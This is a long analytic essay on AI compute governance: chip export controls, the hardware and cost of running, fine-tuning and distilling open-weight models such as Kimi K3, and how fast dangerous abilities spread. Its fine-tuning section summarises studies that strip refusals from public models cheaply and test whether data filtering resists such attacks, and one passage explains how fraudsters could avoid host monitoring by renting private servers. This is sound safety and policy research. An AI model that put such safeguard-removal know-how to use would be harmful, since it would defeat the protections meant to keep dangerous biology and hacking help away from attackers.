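In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord tried to measure whether ability is moving out of the weights and into the computation used to run the model. On a set of hard mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised a model's score by 6 percentage points when the length of its reasoning stayed the same. It also taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. By this count, 82% of the improvement requires extra computation each time the model is used. Ord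 concludes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning improves answers of a fixed length too little to drive progress.

One objection is that developers can train the results of long reasoning back into the weights. Ord describes how this worked in AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network proposed moves and rated positions without looking ahead. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which produced better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle over 4.9 million games.

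By the end of training, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, while the world's best human players were in the low 3,000s. Training had moved a great deal of ability into the weights, so someone who obtained them would have had professional-level play for almost nothing. To get superhuman play, they would still have had to pay for the computing power to run the search.

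Ord doubts anyone can be sure the same cycle works for language models, since it might stall early or need ever larger models. Running the cycle takes a lot of compute, so chip controls could limit which developers attempt it. But if a developer succeeds and publishes the resulting model, everyone who downloads it gets the improvement without having to run the original reasoning.

More recent evidence leans towards the objection. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at the longest tasks that successive frontier models complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The models' costs have not risen relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete kept doubling about every three months. Ord had earlier concluded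 the opposite in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a bigger task takes more computing, just as it takes a person more hours, and that this differs from paying more for the same work. A week-long project does need more chips than an hour's work. But if the model's cost relative to human labour is steady or falling, anyone who could afford to hire a person for the project can afford the model.

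The other objection is that running a model keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, and that the data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin. Amodei gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all standard tests and cost users about a tenth as much. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in two and a half years. Much of the saving came from a better model, so a user who keeps the old weights would not get all of it, but can download a newer public model instead. Chip controls can withhold the part of the saving that comes from better hardware.

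Ord's argument would fail if developers regularly trained long reasoning back into models they then published, or if costs fell as fast as the reasoning got longer. Both seem to be happening to some extent. A new ability may be expensive to use at first but cheap a couple of years later.

The shift to inference also affects which rules work. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, includes the American chip controls among the policies that depend on models getting their abilities from large pre-training runs. The shift is a serious problem for laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, but a limit on how many chips a country can buy also limits inference, provided that it covers the right chips. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia's H20, which the United States still allowed into China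 in early 2025, was good at running models even though the H100 had 6.7 times its computing performance. Lin and Heim called for the government to stop the H20's export for that reason, as did ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*.

### Who reaches a dangerous ability first

If falling costs only postpone the spread of an ability, the value of chip controls depends partly on what people can do in the meantime. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide the usual model for thinking about this. Money buys computation at a rate that improves as chips improve, and computation buys performance at a rate that improves as algorithms improve:

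Performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(money invested))

Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly a factor of four each year. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also advance.

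Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today, the cost falls by three quarters each year, and everyone's budget stays the same.

| Actor | Budget for one model | When it can train the ability | What the $100 million budget buys by then, at today's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | now | $100 million of training |
| Smaller company | $6 million | after 2 years | $1.6 billion of training |
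| Individual | $25,000 | after 6 years | $410 billion of training |

By the time the smaller company reaches the same ability, the large investor has moved on to others, some perhaps more dangerous. Amodei explains that a better model is worth so much that when a discovery halves the cost of training, companies don't keep the savings but spend the same amount or more to train a better model. Their budgets have risen steeply, from a few million dollars for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million or so for GPT-4, and they keep many of their best algorithms secret. The rising budgets and the secrecy both widen the lead beyond what the table shows.

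Pilz and colleagues conclude that the actors with the most compute will usually be the first to encounter a new dangerous ability. They call the time before malicious or careless actors have the same ability the critical period. During this period, the leading developers can test what their models do, warn governments and build defences with models that attackers do not have yet. Anthropic, for instance, reports that Firefox's developers, with early access to one of its models, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz suggest that governments may sometimes want to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute, in addition to preparing for a world in which dangerous abilities are widespread.

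The basic model assumes that actors use only models they have trained themselves, which no longer holds once a model is published. In the example, if the smaller company publishes its model after two years, the individual has the ability after two years instead of six. If the large investor publishes today, nobody has to wait and there is no critical period. But publication gives others only the abilities of that one model, and anyone who wants something better must still wait for costs to fall or for the next release.

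A chip control can therefore protect people from a public model only by delaying when someone willing to publish it can train it. As a rough guide, if costs fall fourfold a year, as in the example, an actor with a quarter of the compute is one year behind, and an actor with a tenth of it is 20 months behind. Both delays fall within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes the United States could have in 2028 if it closed the gaps in its controls. In May 2026, however, Anthropic put the actual lead at only "at least several months". It blames smuggled chips, data centres abroad and the distillation of American models.

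Heim's factory analogy, which is his reason for expecting controls to limit deployment, is also a reason to expect only a short delay before the next capable public model. A country's total stock of chips matters less for one training run than for everything else, because a developer with few chips can put a larger share of them into its most important model. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of its American rival's compute but devotes five times as large a share to one run. The gap for that run is then only twofold, which means a delay of six months in the earlier example, or less than four months if costs fell tenfold a year. The delay could grow if training came to need hundreds of thousands of the best chips at once, as Heim thinks it might, or if a leader's own AI systems sped up its research in ways that others could not copy.

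Delay also doesn't help if the leading developer fails to notice the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only once a model is widely available. The largest investors also won't always be the first to develop a dangerous ability. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed, and similar tools could be important in designing biological weapons. A small laboratory could build one without coming near any limit on chips.

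In some fields a better model may not help the defender much. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defenders in those fields would have to use any time gained to control what an attacker needs besides the model, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

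## How much hardware it takes to run a public model

Both sides of the debate accept that one person can run one copy of a public model. By the earlier estimate, a single chip could do the arithmetic for a 100-million-token job in about six hours. But a small user usually needs much more hardware than the arithmetic requires, because the computer also has to hold the weights in memory and read the active ones again for every token it generates.

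### Memory and bandwidth

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In all but one of its 93 layers, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. The choice changes from token to token, so all 2.8 trillion weights must be quickly accessible, although only 104 billion are active for each token.

At four bits (half a byte) per weight, 2.8 trillion weights would take 1.4 TB. The published files are larger. A cloud company measured them at 1,560.94 GB in Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the same 1.56 TB. There are two reasons for the difference. Every 32 weights share an extra eight-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits. Moonshot AI also keeps some parts at 16 bits, including the attention layers and two experts that every token uses, according to the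 chip research firm SemiAnalysis (2026). The dimensions on the model card imply that the 896 selectable experts contain about 2.72 trillion weights and everything else about 55 billion, which accounts for the file size:

2.72 trillion × 4.25 bits + 55 billion × 16 bits ≈ 1.56 TB

Memory determines whether the model runs at all, and bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, determines how fast. Each new token requires the chips to read every active weight once, so for a single user:

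Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights per token

K3 uses 137 GB of weights per token. The experts chosen for one token come to about 49 billion weights, or 26 GB. The 55 billion weights that every token uses are stored at 16 bits each and add 111 GB. Counting all 104 billion active weights at half a byte each would give 52 GB, which is much too low.

Nvidia's B300 accelerator can read about 8 TB a second, so eight of them could read K3's active weights at most 467 times a second. In practice they are slower. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used open-source program for running models, reports 111 tokens a second for one user on eight chips of this generation. Sixteen chips have twice the bandwidth but reached only 118, because the chips must exchange partial results in every layer and adding chips does not shorten that exchange.

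Speculative decoding gets around part of the limit. A small second model guesses the next few tokens, and K3 checks all the guesses in one pass, so it can produce several tokens each time it reads its weights. vLLM reached 331 tokens a second this way on eight chips and 370 on sixteen. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on programming tasks and 2.6 on creative writing.

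The bandwidth limit is easiest to see on a laptop. SQLite Cloud's *Waste engine* (2026) describes a program that runs K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. The program compresses the weights used by every token to about 27 GB and keeps them in memory, but leaves the experts on the laptop's solid-state drive. Each token needs about 17 GB of experts, and the drive delivers 12.8 GB a second. The laptop produces one token every three seconds and spends more than half of that time reading the drive. In one of Hyperstack's tests, K3 used 344 tokens to work out how three friends should split a bill. The laptop would take about 17 minutes to produce that answer, and nearly ten years to finish the 100-million-token job.

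### Why each token is cheaper with more users

When a model serves one user, most of the hardware is idle. The older H800 can do the arithmetic for one K3 token in 0.2 milliseconds, but even the newer B300 needs 17 milliseconds to read the weights for it. If the chips produce tokens for many users in the same step, they can read each weight once and apply it to every user's text.

In a mixture-of-experts model the saving builds up slowly, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the choices were random, K3's chips would have to read these amounts:

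| Users served at once | Weights read in one step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 8 | 305 GB | 38 GB |
| 64 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 1,024 | 1,557 GB | 1.5 GB |

With eight users, almost all the saving from serving them together comes from sharing the weights that every token uses. With a thousand users, each step uses every expert, so the chips read the whole model, but that one read serves a thousand tokens.

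Users cannot share their context, the stored record of the text each is working with. Context takes roughly 26 kilobytes per token, based on Hyperstack's log. SemiAnalysis's *Kimi K3* (2026) replayed recorded programming sessions in which the model typically had 142,000 tokens of input. At that length, one user's context takes nearly 4 GB, and a thousand users would need almost 4 TB for context, more than twice the size of the model. The chips also have to read each user's context at every step, which limits how cheap a token can get.

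A private user running one conversation pays for hardware that could serve many people. Eight chips serving that conversation at 111 tokens a second produce about 14 tokens a second each. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip in high-throughput configurations, although that figure may include tokens the model reads as well as those it writes.

### The minimum for Kimi K3, and the recommended 64

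A server usually holds eight accelerators. Eight with 192 GB of memory each, such as Nvidia's B200, have 1,536 GB in total. The cloud company Spheron calculates that this is about 25 GB too little for K3's files, without counting the memory needed for context. Eight B300s, with 288 GB each, have 2,304 GB, which leaves about 743 GB free after the files are loaded. K3 therefore fits on one B300 server but needs two B200 servers.

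vLLM gives these as the minimum, eight B300s or sixteen B200s, and also supports eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators. SemiAnalysis's tests agree on the Nvidia chips. The vLLM recipe for K3 adds a configuration with sixteen H200s, an older Nvidia chip with 141 GB. A buyer who cannot get the newest chips can therefore use more of the older ones.

Hyperstack used an older chip, the 80 GB H100, and ran K3 on 32 of them in four servers. It argues that no other number of H100s would work. Its method divides every layer evenly among the chips, so the number of chips must divide evenly into both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. The largest number that does is 32, and the next largest, 16, would not provide enough memory to hold the weights. This rule applies only to that method. SemiAnalysis ran K3 on two B200 servers by also splitting the model between groups of layers.

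The H100 set-up worked but was slow, generating 5.8 tokens a second for one user and 14 in total for four simultaneous requests. The servers communicated over ordinary Ethernet, and H100s cannot multiply four-bit weights directly, so the chips had to convert them first. Hyperstack writes that K3's full context of a million tokens was available, but its log shows that the memory set aside for context had room for only 140,352.

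Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators because the model runs more efficiently when more chips share fast connections, according to the company's launch post. The model card confirms the model's size and four-bit format but gives no minimum number of chips.

Once eight B300s have loaded the weights, they have room for about 3.25 million tokens of context. In SemiAnalysis's replay, total output rose until about eight sessions were running at once. Beyond that, the sessions displaced each other's stored context, and the chips had to process the same text again. They could have reused 95% of the input, but less than 10% of it was still in memory. Sixty-four B300s have 18.4 TB of memory. If they share one copy of the weights, they have about 16.9 TB left, 23 times as much as eight B300s have. The real advantage is smaller, because such installations often keep several copies of the weights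 that every token uses.

A company with thousands of customers may therefore well want 64 chips. Somebody with one task needs only the minimum. Runpod, which rents out eight-chip B300 machines, recommends one of these machines for evaluation and light internal use. People who accept slower answers can use even less hardware, as the laptop example shows.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers usually train models with 16-bit weights, and rounding these to four bits cuts the memory they need by roughly three quarters. It also makes the model faster for a single user, since the chips have fewer bytes to read.

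K3's format, MXFP4, represents each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a scaling factor that its group of 32 weights shares. If a weight is 0.043 and the scaling factor is 1/64, dividing the weight by the factor gives 2.75. The nearest permitted value is 3, so the file stores 3 and the model computes with 3/64, or about 0.047. This weight is off by 9%, but each output is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel.

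Rounding tends to harm reasoning models more because their outputs are so long, according to an InfoQ (2025) article on an earlier Kimi model. Moonshot AI addresses this with quantisation-aware training, which uses rounded weights during the later stages of training so that the model learns to compensate for the errors. K3's published weights were trained this way, so running them at four bits loses nothing compared with the model that Moonshot AI released.

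Going below four bits does lose something. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* (2026), from a company that publishes compressed versions of public models, compares several of its files with the original:

| File size | Average bits per weight | Same next token as the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 100% | 1.46 |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% | 2.36 |
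| 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 2.58 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's prediction of the next token in a text is. A value of 2 means the prediction is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The third column shows how often the compressed model's first choice matches the original's. Unsloth calls this "accuracy", which is misleading because a model can choose a different word and still solve the problem, or match the original on nearly every word and get the decisive one wrong.

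Small disagreements add up over a long answer. If they were independent, the 861 GB version would match the original for 20 tokens in a row about 13% of the time, and the 594 GB version less than 1% of the time. Their effect on success in long programming tasks is unclear without testing the files on such tasks.

The method of compression can matter more than the size of the file. Unsloth reports that another group's 619 GB file had a perplexity of 54.6, far worse than Unsloth's own smaller file. Unsloth has an interest in that comparison, but the gap is very large. Unsloth's method gives the more sensitive layers extra bits, which is why its "1-bit" file averages 1.7 bits. The laptop program cuts the experts' weights to about three bits each, which gives them an average error of 19.4%, compared with 15.2% at four bits in the program's own format.

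The smallest of Unsloth's files needs 610 GB of memory. Unsloth suggests running it on a large Nvidia workstation, or on a Mac Studio, Apple's high-end desktop, linked to a second machine with 128 GB. Kimi K2.6, an earlier model with a trillion weights, also takes up 610 GB, but at full precision, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*. Someone with that much memory can therefore run either the older model intact or the newer one heavily rounded. Figures on next-token agreement can't show which would work better.

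### Four sizes of public model

| Model | Weights | Memory | Hardware | Rough price of the hardware | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB plus context | Eight B300s | $500,000 | Strongest public model in summer 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 610 GB plus context | Four B300s or eight H200s | $250,000 for the B300s | An earlier generation of the same series |
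| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 422 GB in use, at four bits | One Mac Studio with 512 GB | $9,500 | Among the strongest public models of early 2025 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | About 15 to 20 GB, at four bits | A laptop with 32 GB | $2,000 to $3,000 | Able to review a program of 40 files |

The prices are only orders of magnitude. The first two assume that a server with eight B300s costs half a million dollars, and the third is what Apple charged for the Mac Studio in 2025. DeepSeek's V4, with 1.6 trillion weights, falls between the first two rows. At 4.25 bits per weight, it would need about 850 GB of memory, which four B300s could provide.

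The second row's hardware comes from vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a configuration with four B200s that gives each user about 50 tokens a second. Models of this size also run on desktop computers. In July 2025, Willison (2025) relayed a developer's report that the first Kimi K2 ran on two Mac Studios at a "quite usable" speed. According to Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra*, the engineer Jeff Geerling later ran the reasoning version of K2 on four linked Mac Studios. They generated about 28 tokens a second, or about 2.4 million a day, and drew less than 500 watts, about as much as a gaming computer.

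A DEV Community user ran DeepSeek R1 on a single Mac Studio and measured 11 tokens a second with a long prompt. That is about a quarter of the theoretical limit set by the machine's bandwidth, similar to the fraction that the eight data-centre chips achieved with K3.

The smallest model in the table is the one most people could run today. One person used it to audit the laptop program for K3, 23 files in C and 17 in Python, and posted the result below the SQLite Cloud announcement. The review covered security, the correctness of the mathematics and the likely speed on other machines. It was inconsistent about the compression method, first described as having codebooks trained on the model's weights and later as flawed for having no learned codebooks. The same laptop program ran a Kimi model with 48 billion weights at 8.9 tokens a second in 8 GB of memory.

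How much ability a user gives up by moving down the table depends on the task. codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 points on its combined index, fourth among 580 models and behind Claude Fable 5 with 59.9. The next public model, the smaller GLM-5.2, scored 91.2% on graduate-level science questions, about two points below K3. But in Moonshot AI's own comparison, it scored only 13% on very long software projects, against K3's 42%. The bigger machine therefore adds little for exam-style questions but a lot for a task like a week's programming.

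### Paying by the token, renting and buying

The cheapest way to use K3 occasionally is to pay a company that already runs it for thousands of customers. SemiAnalysis found seven such hosts on 30 July 2026, three days after Moonshot AI published the weights. All charged at least $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

Agents can cost less per token than these prices suggest, because they resend nearly the same long text at every turn, and hosts can store the processed version and charge less for it. Moonshot AI charges $0.30 per million tokens for stored input and finds that over 90% of the input in programming work qualifies. In the sessions SemiAnalysis recorded, a typical turn had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, which comes to about 9 cents. A session of 65 such turns would cost less than $6.

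Renting hardware by the hour makes sense when the user wants control over the model or keeps the chips busy. On Hyperstack, 32 H100s cost $64 an hour at the cheapest rate, which lets the company take the machines back at any time. Getting from an empty account to a working model there took 52 minutes and cost $55, mostly to download the files.

For the 100-million-token job, if all the tokens are output, the routes compare like this:

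| Route | Tokens per second | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 from a hosting company | Depends on how many requests run at once | Depends on the same | $1,500 |
| K3 on eight rented B300s, one user, with speculative decoding | 331 | 3.5 days | $4,000, assuming $48 an hour |
| K3 on 32 rented H100s, four requests at once | 14 | 83 days | $127,000 |
| K2 on four Mac Studios that the user owns | 28 | 41 days | About $40,000 for the machines and under $100 for electricity |
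| K3 on a 64 GB laptop | 0.33 | Almost 10 years | The price of the laptop |

Running the model on H100s can cost less than Hyperstack's figure. The company did not tune the system for speed or use speculative decoding, and it sent only four requests at a time to a server that could accept 49. The B300 row is a better guide to what a competent small user would pay. At the assumed $48 an hour, renting the machine costs less than $15 per million tokens only if it generates more than 890 output tokens a second, which is more than one user can get from it. A group that splits its work into many parallel requests could get more tokens a second and so pay less for each.

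Buying hardware costs less than renting it only if it is used steadily for a long time. On the same assumptions, a $500,000 server costs as much as 10,400 hours of rent, or 14 months of running day and night, before electricity and maintenance. A Mac Studio is much cheaper to buy, but it answers more slowly and usually has to run a model smaller than K3.

An individual with nothing to hide has little reason to buy or rent hardware, since a hosted session with K3 costs a few dollars. The host sees every request and can refuse or report it, so this route works for a fraudster only while the requests look harmless. A criminal group that wants privacy can rent a server for a few days or buy desktop computers. The desktops limit it to a few million tokens a day from a model of K2's size, which is plenty for drafting fraudulent messages but would support only a handful of busy agents.

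Companies with confidential data can rent at first and buy once they can keep the machines busy. A state that expects to lose access to foreign cloud companies has a reason to buy even when renting is cheaper. A state or a large company can easily afford its first eight-chip server.

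## How much compute it takes to fine-tune, extend or distill a public model

Someone with an eight-chip server can change a public model as well as run it. Fine-tuning is the cheapest change. Distilling the model into a smaller one costs more, and training it further until it clearly surpasses the original costs far more again. The original training run is a convenient yardstick for all three. By the training formula, each token takes about 6 FLOP per active weight, in the original run and in any later one. If somebody updates all the weights of the same model, the number of weights cancels out:

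Share of original compute = new training tokens ÷ original training tokens

Assuming, as earlier, that Kimi K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about three millionths of the pretraining compute. Reaching 1% would take 300 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the formula implies.

### Fine-tuning a small set of added weights

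Memory is a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning a large model than arithmetic. During training, the chips must store each weight, the size and direction of its next adjustment, and running averages of its earlier adjustments. In a common set-up, this takes 16 bytes per weight. Fine-tuning all 2.8 trillion of K3's weights this way would require about 45 TB, the memory of 156 B300 chips, even if the run took only minutes.

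Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added ones. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and adjusts only those two:

New matrix = W + B × A

K3 has an internal width of 7,168, so a square matrix of that width contains 51.4 million weights. If B and A are each 16 numbers wide on their short side, together they contain 2 × 7,168 × 16 = 229,376 weights, or 0.45% as many. Adding weights in the same proportion to the 55 billion that every token uses would add roughly 250 million. At 16 bytes each, these take up 4 GB of memory, and a server with eight B300s has more than 700 GB free after loading K3. In principle, the smallest server that can run K3 can therefore also fine-tune it, if the software can train on top of four-bit weights.

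LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. The chips still have to run each token forward through the whole model and trace the error back through it, and they skip only the step that works out adjustments for the frozen weights. That leaves about 4 FLOP per active weight instead of 6. For 100 million tokens:

4 × 104 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about two millionths of the compute used to train K3. If each chip performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an eight-chip server would finish in about seven hours, which costs $350 at the $48 an hour assumed earlier.

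*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites studies in which researchers removed the safeguards from public models for a few hundred dollars or less.

### Whether fine-tuning adds dangerous skill or exposes it

A model's knowledge and capabilities limit how dangerous it is without safeguards. If fine-tuning with little compute only exposes abilities the model already has, its developer can estimate the worst case before release. But if such fine-tuning adds new abilities, a model that looked harmless in testing could later become dangerous in the hands of someone with very few chips.

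*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it publicly in August 2025. OpenAI played the part of a skilled attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had a computing budget of at least $1 million. That budget is an assumption about the attacker, not the amount OpenAI spent. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million rents 500,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million that OpenAI's model card gives for training gpt-oss-120b.

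The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to maximize one version's ability in biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data, and another version's ability in hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's private model o3 and with three public models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

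The biology scores rose considerably, partly because the fine-tuned model stopped refusing to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it would not answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. It still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built a data set to address that weakness. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

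The researchers trained the model on 264 security puzzles, but its hacking score on a separate professional-level set rose by less than the margin of error. No model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals, and the browser provided useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues think the model had already had so much general training of this kind that adding more on security alone made little difference.

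Using more compute when running the model also helped little. Letting several copies of the model vote on biology questions did not raise the score. Solving 75% of the professional hacking puzzles would take an estimated 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a downloaded program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably reveal the attack.

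The study suggests that moderate fine-tuning of an extensively trained model mostly brings out ability it already has. It is weaker evidence that nobody could add more ability, because the data sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in a result that allowed the release. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the competing public models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

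Newer public models can do some of what gpt-oss could not. Kimi K3 completed a multi-step attack scenario in one of ten attempts, though in a different test. K3 is far larger and had its own full training run, and nobody could have made it by modifying gpt-oss with little compute.

#### Models that never learned the material

If fine-tuning exposes what a model knows, a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. OpenAI did a little of this with gpt-oss, roughly halving the weight it gave several biology data sets in training. This seems to have made no difference. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a private model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced.

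In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of all documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

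The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but not itself hazardous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on the remaining questions, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

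The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of it. As a share of the original training this was:

305 million ÷ 550 billion = 0.055%

The filtered models withstood all 10,000 steps of the attack, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. But the attack took only 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. An attack a hundred times as long would cost only about $10,000.

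The researchers expect data to be harder to get than compute. Experts spent over $200,000 making the relatively harmless data and test questions used in the study, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need. An attacker can also get around the filter without training, because a filtered model could still use information from a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard reduced this, but no combination the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Someone who can find the right passage may not need the model to read it, so this weakness matters most when the hard part is combining many sources.

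The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and far from competitive, which leaves open whether filtering works on a model like K3. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect changes with model size. They removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When they blanked out individual medical tokens in the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they discarded whole documents instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the compute.

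An attacker can fine-tune the finished model on medical text instead of repeating its training, so the factor of 7,000 does not apply. At the largest size, undoing the token filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method of erasing knowledge after training. But as models grew, the attack needed a smaller share of their original training compute. If that trend continues up to models a thousand times as large, restoring the missing knowledge could still take little compute compared with training them. Rathi and Radford did not have the resources to test this.

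Filtering also has to happen before release, and like pre-release testing, it depends on the developer choosing to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before publishing weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously once other people can alter the weights.

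For chip controls, it makes little difference whether an attacker exposes knowledge that a model already has or restores facts that its developer filtered out of the training data. The first costs a few hundred dollars, and the second takes more effort, but mostly to find and prepare the right text.

### Distilling a public model into a smaller one

Fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size, so K3 still needs its server afterwards. Distillation can transfer part of a large model's ability to a smaller model that can run on a laptop.

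1. Collect a large set of questions or tasks.
2. Have the large model, the "teacher", write out answers, including its reasoning.
3. Throw away the answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. Fine-tune a smaller model, the "student", on the rest.

A student model can also be trained on text from a private model, as the American complaints about Chinese developers allege. But someone who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to reproduce the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each point in a sentence. If the teacher assigns a 60% probability to one word and 35% to another, the student learns that both are reasonable, whereas the finished text would show it only one.

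DeepSeek made the best-known distilled models in January 2025, using the text-only procedure. It collected about 800,000 examples with the help of R1, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned six smaller public models on them. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | Weights | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
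|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth as many weights as R1 and scores around nine-tenths as high. At four bits per weight, it takes up about 16 GB and R1 about 336 GB. The 7-billion-parameter student easily beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% on the same mathematics problems.

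The smaller students lose much more. The science questions each have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. Measured from that baseline, the 7-billion-parameter student keeps only about half of R1's ability in science, though it keeps 70% in mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter student is not far above guessing in science. A small model can store fewer facts, and longer reasoning cannot replace them. A student also learns mainly what its training examples cover, so one trained on mathematics and code will not necessarily learn the teacher's other skills, such as planning a long project.

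The compute for the 32-billion-parameter student is easy to estimate. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate assumes that an example averaged 5,000 tokens, that R1 wrote four answers for each one DeepSeek kept, and that the student went through the data twice. These three figures are guesses, but changing any of them by a factor of two or three would not affect the conclusion.

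| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher's base model | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
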